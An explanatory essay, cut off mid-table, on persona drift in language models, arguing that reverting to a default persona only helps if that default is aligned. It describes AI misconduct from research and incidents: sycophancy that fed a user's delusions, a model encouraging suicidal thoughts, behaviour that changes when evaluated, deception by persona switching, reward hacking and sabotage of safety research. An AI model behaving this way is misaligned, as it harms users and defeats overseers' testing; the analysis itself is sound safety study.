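# Drift toward the default persona of a language model when that default is misaligned

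## Default personas, assigned personas and two kinds of drift

Companies build chatbots on large language models, which are programs that predict text. A chatbot usually answers in one steady character, that of a polite and helpful assistant. Researchers call such a character a persona, and they call a change in it over the course of an interaction persona drift. In many experiments, the model drifts towards the assistant persona. For example, a model told to play a villain may gradually return to answering as the assistant over a hundred exchanges. This is reassuring if the assistant is good, but if training has left it with harmful dispositions, the same drift would restore them and weaken the effect of any good instructions that a user or developer had added.

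### How one character becomes the default

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Predicting well requires some representation of whoever is writing or speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story completed by a base model, which is a model that has only been pre-trained. In the story, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know. The same skill lets it continue a politician's speech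 or a quarrel on a web forum.

A base model has no default character. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of similar questions are common in its training text (the example is from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*). If the input is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the most likely continuation is an answer. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations, each with a helpful assistant, before the user's request. This changed the model's input but not its weights.

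In post-training, developers change the model's weights by training it on examples of good assistant dialogue, then reinforcing the kinds of response that human raters prefer or that follow a written set of principles. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, 40 contractors ranked competing responses. After enough of this training, the model produces the assistant without sample conversations in its prompt. That assistant is a chat model's default persona, the character it shows when no prompt assigns it another. An assigned persona is a character or set of dispositions that comes from a prompt, usually a system message, which is a block of instructions placed before the conversation.

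Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, have a compact notation for the difference. They write a model's response as

*r* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*p*, *h*, *u*)

where θ stands for the weights, *p* for the system message, *h* for the conversation so far and *u* for the user's latest message. A trained disposition sits in θ and an assigned one in *p*. Leave *p* empty and what remains is the default.

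One of their test questions shows both the default persona and an assigned one. They asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, how to snipe a local politician. With no system message, it refused. Nothing in the prompt called for a refusal, so the disposition must have come from the weights. With a system message assigning it the part of Michael Scott, the hapless manager in the television comedy *The Office*, the same weights produced a ramble about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the people. Deleting the system message removes the Michael Scott persona, but removing the default refusal requires retraining the model.

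The line between default and assigned personas is harder to see in commercial products, because companies add system messages that users never read. In July 2025 the Grok account on X praised Hitler, and xAI, its developer, blamed instructions that someone had added to the bot's context. If xAI's explanation is right, the persona was assigned, though not by the people talking to the bot.

### Reversion and departure

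The term "persona drift" refers to two different findings, one of which concerns assigned personas. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned Gemma 3 27B the persona of Lestat de Lioncourt, a vampire, and asked how to kill someone in the most painful way. At the start of the dialogue, the model answered in character, mentioning pressure points and the solar plexus. After 102 rounds, with the system message still in place, it flatly refused. Over long dialogues, the responses of models with assigned personas also grew steadily more like those of the same models without one.

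Models can also drift away from their default assistant persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, gave three open-weight models no system message and let them talk with simulated users for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual character in coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it in conversations with emotionally distressed users or about the nature of AI. In one case, a Llama model encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. Most such changes are milder. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, interrupted long programming sessions with unrelated questions. A model that says it has no preferences in a fresh chat would name Python as its favourite language deep into a session. Of the 23 models they tested on one representative session, 17 lost at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner.

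The literature uses one term for both kinds of drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, define it as divergence from an assigned role. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, define it as movement away from the personality that the provider specified. Both papers cite the same 2024 experiments by Kenneth Li and colleagues, in which drift set in within eight rounds of conversation, and each treats them as an example of drift in its own sense. Ding and colleagues cite work on assigned characters fading and work on the default assistant slipping in a single list. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) handles this better by discussing the two lines of work under separate headings.

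From here on, drift means any change in a model's persona over an interaction. Reversion is drift from an assigned persona back toward the default. In the notation above, *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*p*, *h*, *u*) comes to resemble *f*<sub>θ</sub>(∅, *h*, *u*), the same model with an empty system message, as the history *h* grows. Departure is drift from the default toward another character, in which *f*<sub>θ</sub>(∅, *h*, *u*) moves away from *f*<sub>θ</sub>(∅, ∅, *u*), the model in a fresh chat.

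An assigned character can fade without the model reverting to its default persona. Leins and colleagues had models play school pupils with ADHD and scored their symptoms on a clinical scale over 28 turns. A falling score shows that the model is no longer playing the pupil as assigned, but it may be playing a calmer pupil rather than reverting to the assistant. Confirming reversion requires comparing the model's responses with those of its default persona. That default may also shift during a very long conversation, so a model that reverts after a hundred rounds may not behave like the assistant in a fresh chat.

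The two kinds of drift also have different proposed causes. Leins and colleagues cite the hypothesis that roles fade because the system message carries less weight as more text follows it. Understanding AI attributes departure to a feedback loop in which the model predicts text from its context, so one out-of-character reply makes another more likely. Neither explanation depends much on whether the default persona is good.

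### Activations, directions and projections

Researchers can look for drift both in what a model writes and inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, which contains thousands of numbers in a large model. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A direction is an arrow in that space. To find the arrow for a trait, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that do not, average the activations within each group, and subtract one average from the other. A projection measures how far along the arrow a new activation lies.

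As a two-dimensional example, suppose a model's average activation is (4, 3) when it acts as the assistant and (1, −1) when it plays other characters. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives an arrow of length one, (0.6, 0.8). We project an activation onto this arrow by multiplying each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of the arrow and adding the results. The assistant average projects to 4.8 and the average for other characters to −0.2. A new response with activation (2, 1) projects to 2.0, a little under halfway from the other characters to the assistant. A very different activation, (6, −2), also projects to 2.0, because the projection only measures position along the arrow.

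Lu and colleagues built their Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of many role-played characters to the default persona, this way. Directions for single traits such as "evil" or sycophancy are called persona vectors. To test whether a direction influences a trait or only correlates with it, researchers add it to the activations while the model is writing and see whether the behaviour changes, a technique called steering. Marks and colleagues highlight a finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) that system messages and training data shift a model along the same persona vectors. A trained trait and a prompted one can therefore look much alike in the model's activations, although only the trained one remains when the prompt is deleted.

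### What a misaligned default looks like

A misaligned default is a default persona whose dispositions are harmful, deceptive or contrary to its developers' intent, even when the model isn't prompted to behave that way. The term covers cases that look very different to a tester.

Some default personas are openly harmful. A group led by Owain Evans produced one in early 2025 by training a model to write insecure code. When asked about its wishes, the model said it wished to destroy the world. This effect of the training is called emergent misalignment. An ordinary conversation can reveal this kind of default.

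Other default personas are slightly misaligned in every context. The usual example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, told ChatGPT that current science seemed to him like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". The model, GPT-4o, called this incredibly insightful. Over the following weeks it persuaded him that he had invented a kind of mathematics that could break all known encryption. Understanding AI suspects persona drift in cases like this one but admits that it is hard to be sure. The early flattery suggests that the default was already too agreeable, and drifting away from it may have made the problem worse. The origin of sycophancy is disputed. Ko and Geiping report that researchers generally trace it to training on human feedback, but a commenter on the 2025 essay *the void* cites studies that found it in models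 before any such training. In either case the tendency is in the model's weights, and no single compliment looks like a safety failure.

The remaining kind of misaligned default behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. Hua and colleagues (2025) made a harmless version of it. They trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents which stated that it adds type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, only during evaluations. The model then added them whenever the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. A default that was honest only under the same conditions would pass every honesty test it could recognise as a test.

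### Two accounts of what the default is

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call their account the persona selection model. On this view, the assistant is a character, much like David in the story. The model learns many characters in pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them. Each training example acts as evidence about who that character is. A person who slips security holes into code without being asked is probably malicious, or at least careless, so a model that learns to write such code also learns to portray that sort of person. When the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the broad misbehaviour does not appear, as the account predicts. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that the assistant is still an enacted character after post-training, though a more tailored one.

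How much of a model's behaviour its persona explains is an open question, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. At one extreme, the model is a neutral engine that simulates the assistant, and any goals belong to the character. At the other, the model has goals of its own and only plays the assistant. One of their experiments fits neither extreme neatly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. It wrote "heads", the outcome that led to the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes even odds. So the assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues do not think this settles the question, but it is a reason to be careful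 about assuming that the default persona is all that training has put into the weights.

According to Ko and Geiping's summary, the pseudonymous essay *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) argues that post-training never coherently defined the assistant. In this account, the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from pre-training and post-training data that describe many different sorts of assistant. Understanding AI compares the model to an actor hired in 2022 to play a "helpful, honest, harmless AI assistant" and told nothing else. If this is right, the default may be a range of related characters rather than a single settled one, and a model that reverts to it could take on different characters in different conversations.

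The disagreement that matters most for safety is over how tightly post-training determines a model's character. In the comments on the essay, a reader posting as evhub argued that post-training applies enough pressure to override any leanings left from pre-training. Another participant replied that this pressure acts only on behaviour during training, and that many different characters would behave acceptably there, including some that are deceptively misaligned. The reply seems correct. Good behaviour in training rules out only the characters that misbehave there, and the type-hint experiment shows that a model can learn to act one way under evaluation and another way outside it. The exchange does not settle how probable such characters are. Developers of a chat model therefore know a good deal about how its default persona behaves in the situations they have examined, but have to infer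 how it behaves elsewhere. Until someone establishes that the default is good, it is unclear what a model's return to it implies about safety.

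## The argument: what a return to the default can and cannot show about safety

Whether a return to the default persona makes a model safer depends on whether that default is aligned, which experimenters mostly take for granted. In experiments on reversion, a model playing a vampire explains how to hurt someone, and a hundred exchanges later it refuses. Someone who worries about users talking chatbots into harmful behavior might conclude that the behavior corrects itself in long conversations if they share this assumption.

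### The reassuring inference

Written out in full, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A prompt assigned the harmful persona.
2. Over a long interaction, models revert from assigned personas to their default.
3. The default persona is aligned.
4. Therefore the harm fades as the interaction goes on.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues write that reversion to the default persona "can improve certain metrics", safety among them. In their tests, models with assigned personas refused more unsafe requests as dialogues went on, approaching the refusal rate of the same models with no persona. They used seven released models and one kind of test, so their results don't show what reversion would do in a model with a worse default.

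Experimenters have focused most on whether models revert to their default persona, but the conclusion about safety depends on that default being aligned. If the default is manipulative, a model playing a vampire may still drop the role, but it will then manipulate people. Measuring how fast or how reliably a model reverts does not help anyone distinguish this case from one in which the default is aligned.

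The vampire's late refusal is some evidence that the default is aligned, because the model had mostly returned to its default by then. But researchers could get the same evidence by asking the question in a fresh chat with no system message. The hundred rounds of conversation only help show that the model reverts. A refusal to explain how to kill someone is also weak evidence about subtler faults, such as flattering or deceiving users. Good answers in a fresh chat also wouldn't show that the default is aligned deep in a long conversation, where the model returns to it.

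In some real cases, no prompt assigned the harmful behaviour. GPT-4o spent weeks encouraging Allan Brooks's baseless mathematical theories, though nobody had asked it to flatter him. When such behaviour comes from training, the model has no assigned persona to drift away from.

### Four cases

A default can be aligned or misaligned, and a prompt can push the model towards something harmful or something beneficial. That gives four combinations.

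| Default persona | Assigned persona | Effect of reversion |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Harmful, such as the vampire | The harm fades |
| Aligned | Beneficial, such as a patient tutor | The benefit fades, but the model stays safe |
| Misaligned | Harmful, such as a bully | The default's own harm replaces the bullying |
| Misaligned | Beneficial, such as an adviser told never to pressure anyone | The protection fades and the harm returns |

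Only the vampire over an aligned default fits the reassuring inference. The bully over a misaligned default is the case most likely to fool an observer. If the default is a flatterer, compliments gradually replace the bullying, and a graph of hostile remarks would slope downwards just as it does for a model with a good default. An observer therefore has to look at the level where the decline stops and at which kinds of harm the graph doesn't measure.

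Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested ordinary released models, which refuse most plainly dangerous requests when they have no assigned persona. By that measure, the results cover only the two cases with an aligned default. Predictions about a misaligned default are extrapolated from the same mechanism.

### A numerical illustration

A toy model makes the symmetry between these cases easier to see. The numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted them to an experiment. Score a model's misalignment from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Call the default's score *d* and the score after *t* turns *m*<sub>t</sub>, and suppose that the distance from the default shrinks by a fifth each turn:

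*m*<sub>t+1</sub> = *m*<sub>t</sub> + 0.2(*d* − *m*<sub>t</sub>)

Applying the rule repeatedly gives

*m*<sub>t</sub> = *d* + 0.8<sup>t</sup>(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *d*)

If a good default scores 0.05 and a villain prompt starts the model at 0.80, the initial gap is 0.75. After ten turns, 0.8<sup>10</sup> (about 0.107) of that gap remains, so the score is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. If a bad default scores 0.80 and a safety prompt starts the model at 0.05, the same decay brings the score to 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72 after ten turns.

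| Turn | Villain prompt over a good default | Safety prompt over a bad default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.79 |

The model with the bad default scores better up to the third turn, so a tester who ran only short conversations would wrongly choose it.

Over an endless conversation, the villain prompt adds a total of 0.75 ÷ 0.2 = 3.75 points of misalignment. The safety prompt likewise prevents at most 3.75 points in total, however long the conversation lasts, while the bad default keeps adding nearly 0.80 points every turn.

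Reminders change where the score settles. If a developer repeats the safety instruction every turn and each reminder lowers the score by 0.05, the model with the bad default settles at 0.55, where the reminder cancels out the pull of the default. Keeping the score at 0.05 would require a reminder that lowers it by 0.15 every turn. Determined users can also hold a good model at 0.30 indefinitely by pushing it 0.05 towards villainy each turn.

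Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More*, propose a similar rule and test it on real models. They write

*D*<sub>t+1</sub> = *D*<sub>t</sub> + *g*<sub>t</sub>(*D*<sub>t</sub>) + *η*<sub>t</sub> − *δ*<sub>t</sub>

where *D* measures how far a model's predictions for the next token differ from those of a reference model (GPT-4.1), *g* is a systematic push, *η* is random noise and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. In one task, models kept rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user urged them to be chattier. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence levelled off instead of growing without limit. Restating the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12%.

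These results support the idea that drift has a limit and that reminders help, but they give much less support to a steady pull like the one in the toy model. Dongre and colleagues looked for a restoring force by plotting each change in divergence against the current level and fitting a line. The toy model would give a slope of −0.2, but their slopes ran from about −1 to −2.4. Random fluctuation around a fixed level alone would produce a slope of −1, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by an ordinary one. Dongre and colleagues also measured distance from a different model, not from the model's own default.

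### Safety instructions can fade too

Developers often correct a model's faults by adding a line to the system message. If a model tends to pressure customers, the line might be "never push a user towards a purchase". This instruction assigns the model a disposition that its weights lack, so it is a deviation from the default, like the vampire persona. Whatever weakens the persona's effect on the model could also weaken the instruction's.

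Luz de Araujo and colleagues give a harmless example. A school sets up a model as a Socratic tutor, which asks pupils questions instead of giving them answers. As the model reverts to its default, it may start explaining instead. The explanations may be correct, but the pupils no longer get the kind of teaching the school chose. If the default were pushy rather than helpful, the same reversion would be a safety problem.

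It is uncertain how well this carries over from characters to safety rules. The personas in those experiments were fictional characters whose manner of speaking the model had to maintain, and a single short prohibition may be easier to follow over a long conversation. Models also follow instructions for longer when the instructions agree with their default behavior, because reverting to the default then changes little. So an experiment showing that a well-behaved model follows its safety instructions for a hundred rounds would be little evidence of how long a badly behaved model would follow the same instructions.

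A prompted persona may also be shallow from the start. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind*, distinguish roles, which a model can play on the surface, from deeper personas with stable values. They cite work by Berczi and Kim in which a helpful assistant role-playing Voldemort refused harmful requests, while a model that researchers had pushed much further into the character did not refuse them. In the first model, the assistant's values still governed what Voldemort would do. If the same holds for a misaligned default, a system message could produce an adviser that seems scrupulous but gives advice that serves the default's ends, even before any drift begins.

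### A manipulation campaign lasting weeks

An inability argument is a safety argument that a model could not cause a given harm even if it tried. Drift might seem to support such an argument. For example, a developer might reason that serious emotional manipulation takes weeks, because the manipulator has to win someone's trust, cut them off from friends and persuade them to hand over their savings. The developer then argues that no model could keep this up, since models drift out of role within a hundred exchanges.

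The argument has some force when a user has created the manipulator by prompt. If a fraudster tells a well-behaved model to play a devoted girlfriend, the model may revert to being an assistant mid-conversation. But a campaign lasting weeks would probably span several conversations, and the fraudster's instructions are back at full strength at the start of each one. In the toy model, average misalignment under the villain prompt is 0.07 over a single conversation of 200 replies, but 0.38 when the 200 replies are split into twenty fresh conversations.

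If the model is manipulative by default, a return to the default gives no protection. The model has no manipulative role to drift out of, because it manipulates people even when nobody has assigned it a role. Instead, the effect of any system message telling it to respect the user's choices would fade. Starting fresh conversations would help in this case, because each one would restore that message's effect. In the toy model, splitting the 200 replies in the same way lowers the average from 0.78 to 0.47.

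The developer's argument therefore assumes that the manipulator came from a prompt, which evidence about drift cannot establish. If a model always returns to its default within a hundred exchanges, a manipulative persona is a less serious threat when it came from a prompt and a more serious one when it is the default.

### A disposition is not a plan

A model would need more than a manipulative default to run such a campaign. It would also need a memory of what a particular person fears, a plan for the coming fortnight and a record of its progress. Training that puts a disposition to manipulate into the weights does not supply these, so they have to come from somewhere else.

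Within a single conversation, much of a model's continuity comes from stored activations. Beckmann and Butlin describe an example from earlier research in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the line, and it guided the words leading up to the rhyme. If a different model took over halfway through, it would receive the words already written but not that representation, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

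A persona that emerges during a conversation also depends partly on stored activations. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as a conscious being. They then shifted the stored activations for the model's earlier turns by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. The experiment was small, and they describe it as preliminary, but it suggests that an acquired persona, like a plan, would not carry over to a new chat, which would start with the default persona.

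This gap in memory is easy to fill. When the same model rereads a saved transcript, it rebuilds nearly the same internal state. An agent that keeps notes can record who trusts it and what to try next. Sometimes the files it works on already contain the information it needs. Owain Evans, in an interview with Qureshi (2026), describes a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks and then set to work on a real codebase for safety research. It tried to sabotage the research. It would have been able to learn from the project's files what there was to sabotage.

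How much the lack of a plan matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model talks with someone once a day and has an 80% chance of being manipulative each day, independently of the other days. The chance that it is manipulative twenty days in a row is about 1%, so a confidence trick that one honest day would expose will probably fail. But about sixteen of the twenty conversations will still be manipulative, which may be enough if the harm comes from steady flattery or pressure. The Brooks case can be explained without GPT-4o having had a plan, because the transcript kept a record of the conversation and each reply only had to agree with what came before.

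A sound argument that a model is unable to manipulate people would need tests of what it can remember and carry through with the tools it will have in use. The tests would have to assume that the model is trying to manipulate. They could show that a manipulative model is currently too disorganised to complete a long deception, but the developer would need to repeat them whenever it added a memory feature.

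### When a model does not come back

Drifting away from a bad default might seem to offer some protection. Lu and colleagues call a model's position on the Assistant Axis "somewhat fragile", and a manipulative default could be equally fragile. A long emotional conversation might then interrupt the manipulation.

A model that leaves a bad character may not take on a better one. A manipulator could become a preacher, or a different manipulator. Lu and colleagues found that moving away from a fairly well-behaved default made models less safe in the cases they studied, but there is no comparable reason to expect that moving away from a bad default would reliably make them safer. Interrupting a bad character also does little good if the model later returns to it.

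Beckmann and Butlin propose that the space of personas contains several attractors, states to which a model tends to return after something has pushed it away. They are most confident that the assistant persona is an attractor. They also see evidence that an "evil" persona is one, because training on bad medical advice and training on reckless extreme sports tips moved models in closely similar directions, even though the data were quite different. They also cite Ududec and colleagues' finding that once a conversation has drawn a model into the evil persona, it is hard to steer it back.

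If a model has a second attractor, a strong enough push could move it there instead of letting it return to its default, even if that default is good. The toy model cannot represent this because it has only one resting point. A model that recovered from a hundred rounds of playing a vampire might still fail to recover from a more skilful attempt to change it. The evidence for a second attractor is weaker than the evidence for the assistant as an attractor, and Beckmann and Butlin present it as partial.

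### In the persona or beneath it

The argument so far assumes that a model's dangerous dispositions belong to some persona. If some of them belong to the underlying network instead, changing the persona would not remove them, and a model with a decent default persona could still be unsafe after reverting to it.

Marks and colleagues call one extreme, a network with goals of its own that only plays the assistant, a "masked shoggoth", after an alien creature in a popular meme. They call the other extreme, a neutral engine, an "operating system". *are we aligning the model or just its mask* connects the shoggoth with deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might pursue its own objective while behaving well in training and evaluation.

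Marks and colleagues place the "router" between the two extremes. Here training has taught the network a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to present, and the choice serves a goal that none of the personas has. For example, if a company trained a model to keep users engaged, the network might learn to try out personas until one held the user's attention. In a manipulation campaign lasting weeks, a change of persona would then be part of the method, and an observer would be wrong to count on drift to disrupt the campaign.

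A model could also deceive people without any of its personas lying. Suppose a network can present Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to present an Alice who lies, or it might learn to present Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither persona lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice never answers questions about them. A tester who interviewed each of them would find both honest. A tool for measuring drift would detect the change of persona but not the deception.

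#### The case for personas

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that a model's goals are mostly those of its personas. First, pre-training already enables a network to simulate characters who pursue goals, and adapting that ability is an easier way to learn good assistant behaviour than developing a new one. They compare this to evolution adapting one ancestral forelimb into many kinds of limb. Second, post-training may do little more than draw out abilities that a network already has. The evidence they cite for this is mixed. In one experiment, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

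Trained models have also been tested outside a chat. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file. A text predictor would do the same, and there was no sign of a separate agent pursuing other goals. This is evidence against a hidden agent that reveals itself whenever it is outside a chat, but only weak evidence against one with a reason to stay hidden.

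Steering experiments give more direct support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a direction for a "toxic persona" inside a model and reports that steering along it strengthens or suppresses emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. But only a fifth of the candidate directions caused misalignment, and the three strongest in another model each caused a different form of it, so there may be several misaligned personas a model can drift into. Steering also shows only that a persona can produce misalignment and cannot rule out other sources.

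Results from changing personas during training are harder to interpret. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises two experiments by Drake and Eberstadt. Removing a persona direction throughout a light form of fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Steering a model away from the direction during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. The second result may be compatible with the persona account, even though it looks like evidence against it. If steering holds a model back from a character that the training data favour, training may shift the weights further towards that character to compensate, and the effect would appear once the steering stopped.

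*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another explanation, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct and steady. It proposes a test that repeats the harmful training while forcing the model to keep answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the assistant still became misaligned, damage to the other characters could not be the whole cause. If the explanation is right, reversion is harder to define for a model damaged this way, because it may have no stable default.

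#### The case for something else

Networks can learn to pursue goals without any persona. Programs have mastered chess and Go through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, without reading human text, so they had no characters to draw on. Language models now also go through a lot of reinforcement learning. A comment on Marks and colleagues' essay cites *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which reinforcement learning starts to have a significant effect as it overtakes pre-training in computing power. In response to the general worry, Marks and colleagues say that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that they did not find personas any less useful for predicting behaviour, though they think this could change.

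Evans takes a similar position in his interview with Qureshi. He guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour runs through personas, and he doubts that there is an alien agent underneath them. He makes a possible exception for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. A model may have a drive to maximise reward that training never fully made part of the assistant's character. If so, it could revert to a pleasant and helpful assistant and still cheat on the next task that has a faulty scoring system.

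*On the functional self of LLMs* suggests that a model has a "deep character" that the assistant persona influences but does not fully account for. The essay's evidence includes conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. A model that had fully absorbed the assistant persona should remain an assistant when it talks to itself, but these conversations ended in what observers called a "spiritual bliss" state. On this view, the character a model settles into when left to itself may differ from the one users normally see.

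People also disagree about whether a good persona would stay good as models improve. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona account is roughly true today. But it argues that no base model has been trained on an example of superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), so training a persona up to that level would mean extrapolating it by a process quite unlike human moral growth. One reply is that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Another predicts that the motivations a model acquires in post-training will mostly persist. Its concern is that developers may reward a persona that only pretends to be good, and that this persona may stop pretending once it has enough power.

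That reply does not clearly distinguish a misaligned persona from a misaligned network. A character that pretends to be good and a hidden agent that plays a good character would behave alike in ordinary tests, and watching a model revert to its default would not reveal either. The difference matters more when developers try to fix the problem, because retraining the assistant's character could in principle correct a character that pretends to be good but might leave a hidden agent unchanged.

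## Long-conversation experiments: where assigned personas end up

To confirm that a faded persona has given way to the default, researchers need to compare the model with the same model, given no persona, after conversations of the same length. Luz de Araujo and colleagues made this comparison in the study that reported the vampire's late refusal.

### Fictional characters over a hundred rounds

The seven models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played eight fictional characters. The system message for HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, described a machine that becomes paranoid and manipulative and tries to eliminate its crew. Other characters were harmless, such as Juno MacGuff, a quick-witted pregnant teenager. In a ninth condition, the models were assigned no persona.

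Every model held two kinds of conversation in each condition. One was an interview about the character's childhood, career and fears. The other was a series of ordinary requests that people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day itinerary for Lyon. Both ran for just over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs. Every conversation fitted within the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so the persona's description always remained in the model's input.

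Asking a test question partway through a conversation, such as one about murder, would change the rest of the conversation. To avoid this, Luz de Araujo and colleagues saved the finished conversations, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points from before the first message to the end, and put every test question directly after each cut. Each answer shows how the model would have responded if asked at that point.

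The safety questions came from XSTest, a set of 450 requests. Some are dangerous, and others only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python script. At first, models playing characters answered more of the dangerous requests than the same models without a persona. In both kinds of conversation, however, their refusal rate later rose to match or exceed the no-persona rate.

A count of refusals alone is an ambiguous sign of reversion, though, because it includes refusals made in character. After 102 rounds, Gemini playing Juno declined to give out Minnie Mouse's home address, saying she was not some Disney character's personal assistant. HAL's system message included the catchphrase "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." Models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests over the interviews. Gemma, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first described the aftermath of a massacre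 for a television show but later refused to. Models without a persona refused harmless requests less often, so some of the added caution was not a return to the default.

The better evidence for reversion comes from personality and vocabulary. As conversations went on, the models' answers to personality questions moved away from the characters' traits and towards those of the no-persona models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used a program that searches for words that distinguish one group of texts from another. It picked out "Magnificent" for Gemini playing Gaston, the boastful hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, and phrases like "As an AI" for models without a persona. The characters' patterns became rarer over the conversation and the assistant's became more common. By the last round, the program found 41.27% fewer patterns separating the two groups (95% confidence interval 36.50 to 45.73%).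 More than half remained, so the characters had only partly faded.

Assigned personas faded at different speeds depending on the topic of conversation. When users asked for recipes and itineraries, scores for staying in character had dropped by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, which kept bringing up the persona, scores were clearly lower only in the final rounds. If safety instructions fade the same way, they would fade soonest in ordinary work, where nobody mentions them.

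If the default had been openly harmful, the models without a persona would have answered dangerous requests, and this experiment could have detected that. It would have missed a default that only flattered or deceived users.

### Whether larger models revert less

Luz de Araujo and colleagues sorted their models into three size classes: the smaller model of each family, the larger one, and Gemini. The rise in refusals of dangerous requests between the first and last rounds was 8.75 points smaller for each step up in size (95% confidence interval 3.93 to 13.57). At face value, this weakens the reassurance about prompted villains, because larger models recover less of their caution over a long conversation.

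However, the larger models also had less to recover, because their refusal rates with a persona were closer to their no-persona rates, by 5.10 points per step. If one model starts 30 points below its default refusal rate and another starts 10 points below, and both end level with their defaults, then both have reverted completely, even though the second model's rate rose only a third as much.

The scores for staying in character are easier to interpret. Larger models kept more of a character's knowledge and manner to the end, so their roles lasted longer. If that trend continues, both villain prompts and good prompts placed over a bad default will wear off more slowly in future models. But three size classes are a weak basis for extrapolation, especially since the largest contains a single model whose size Google has not published.

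### Sarcastic and cold assistants

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested personas closer than film characters to the instructions that companies give chatbots. They told DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give sound advice in either a sarcastic or a cold, machine-like style. A third condition had no style instruction. They then replayed the same 100 scripts of user messages, each 100 turns long, in every condition. The scripts covered entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. DeepSeek-V3 also scored all 90,000 replies, including its own, from 1 to 7 for harm, negative emotion, inappropriateness, empathy and human-likeness.

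Because the user's messages were identical, Reani and colleagues could compare each styled reply with the default reply at the same turn. Their distance to default is

*D* = |*Y*<sub>style</sub> − *Y*<sub>default</sub>|

where *Y* is a reply's score on one of the five scales. If a sarcastic reply scores 5 for inappropriateness and the default reply to the same message scores 1.5, the distance is 3.5. They averaged the distance over the scales relevant to each style: harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness for sarcasm, and empathy and human-likeness for coldness. Taking the distance at each turn allows for changes in the default itself, which a comparison with a fresh chat would miss.

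| Model | Style | Distance in early turns | Distance in late turns | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 | 42% |
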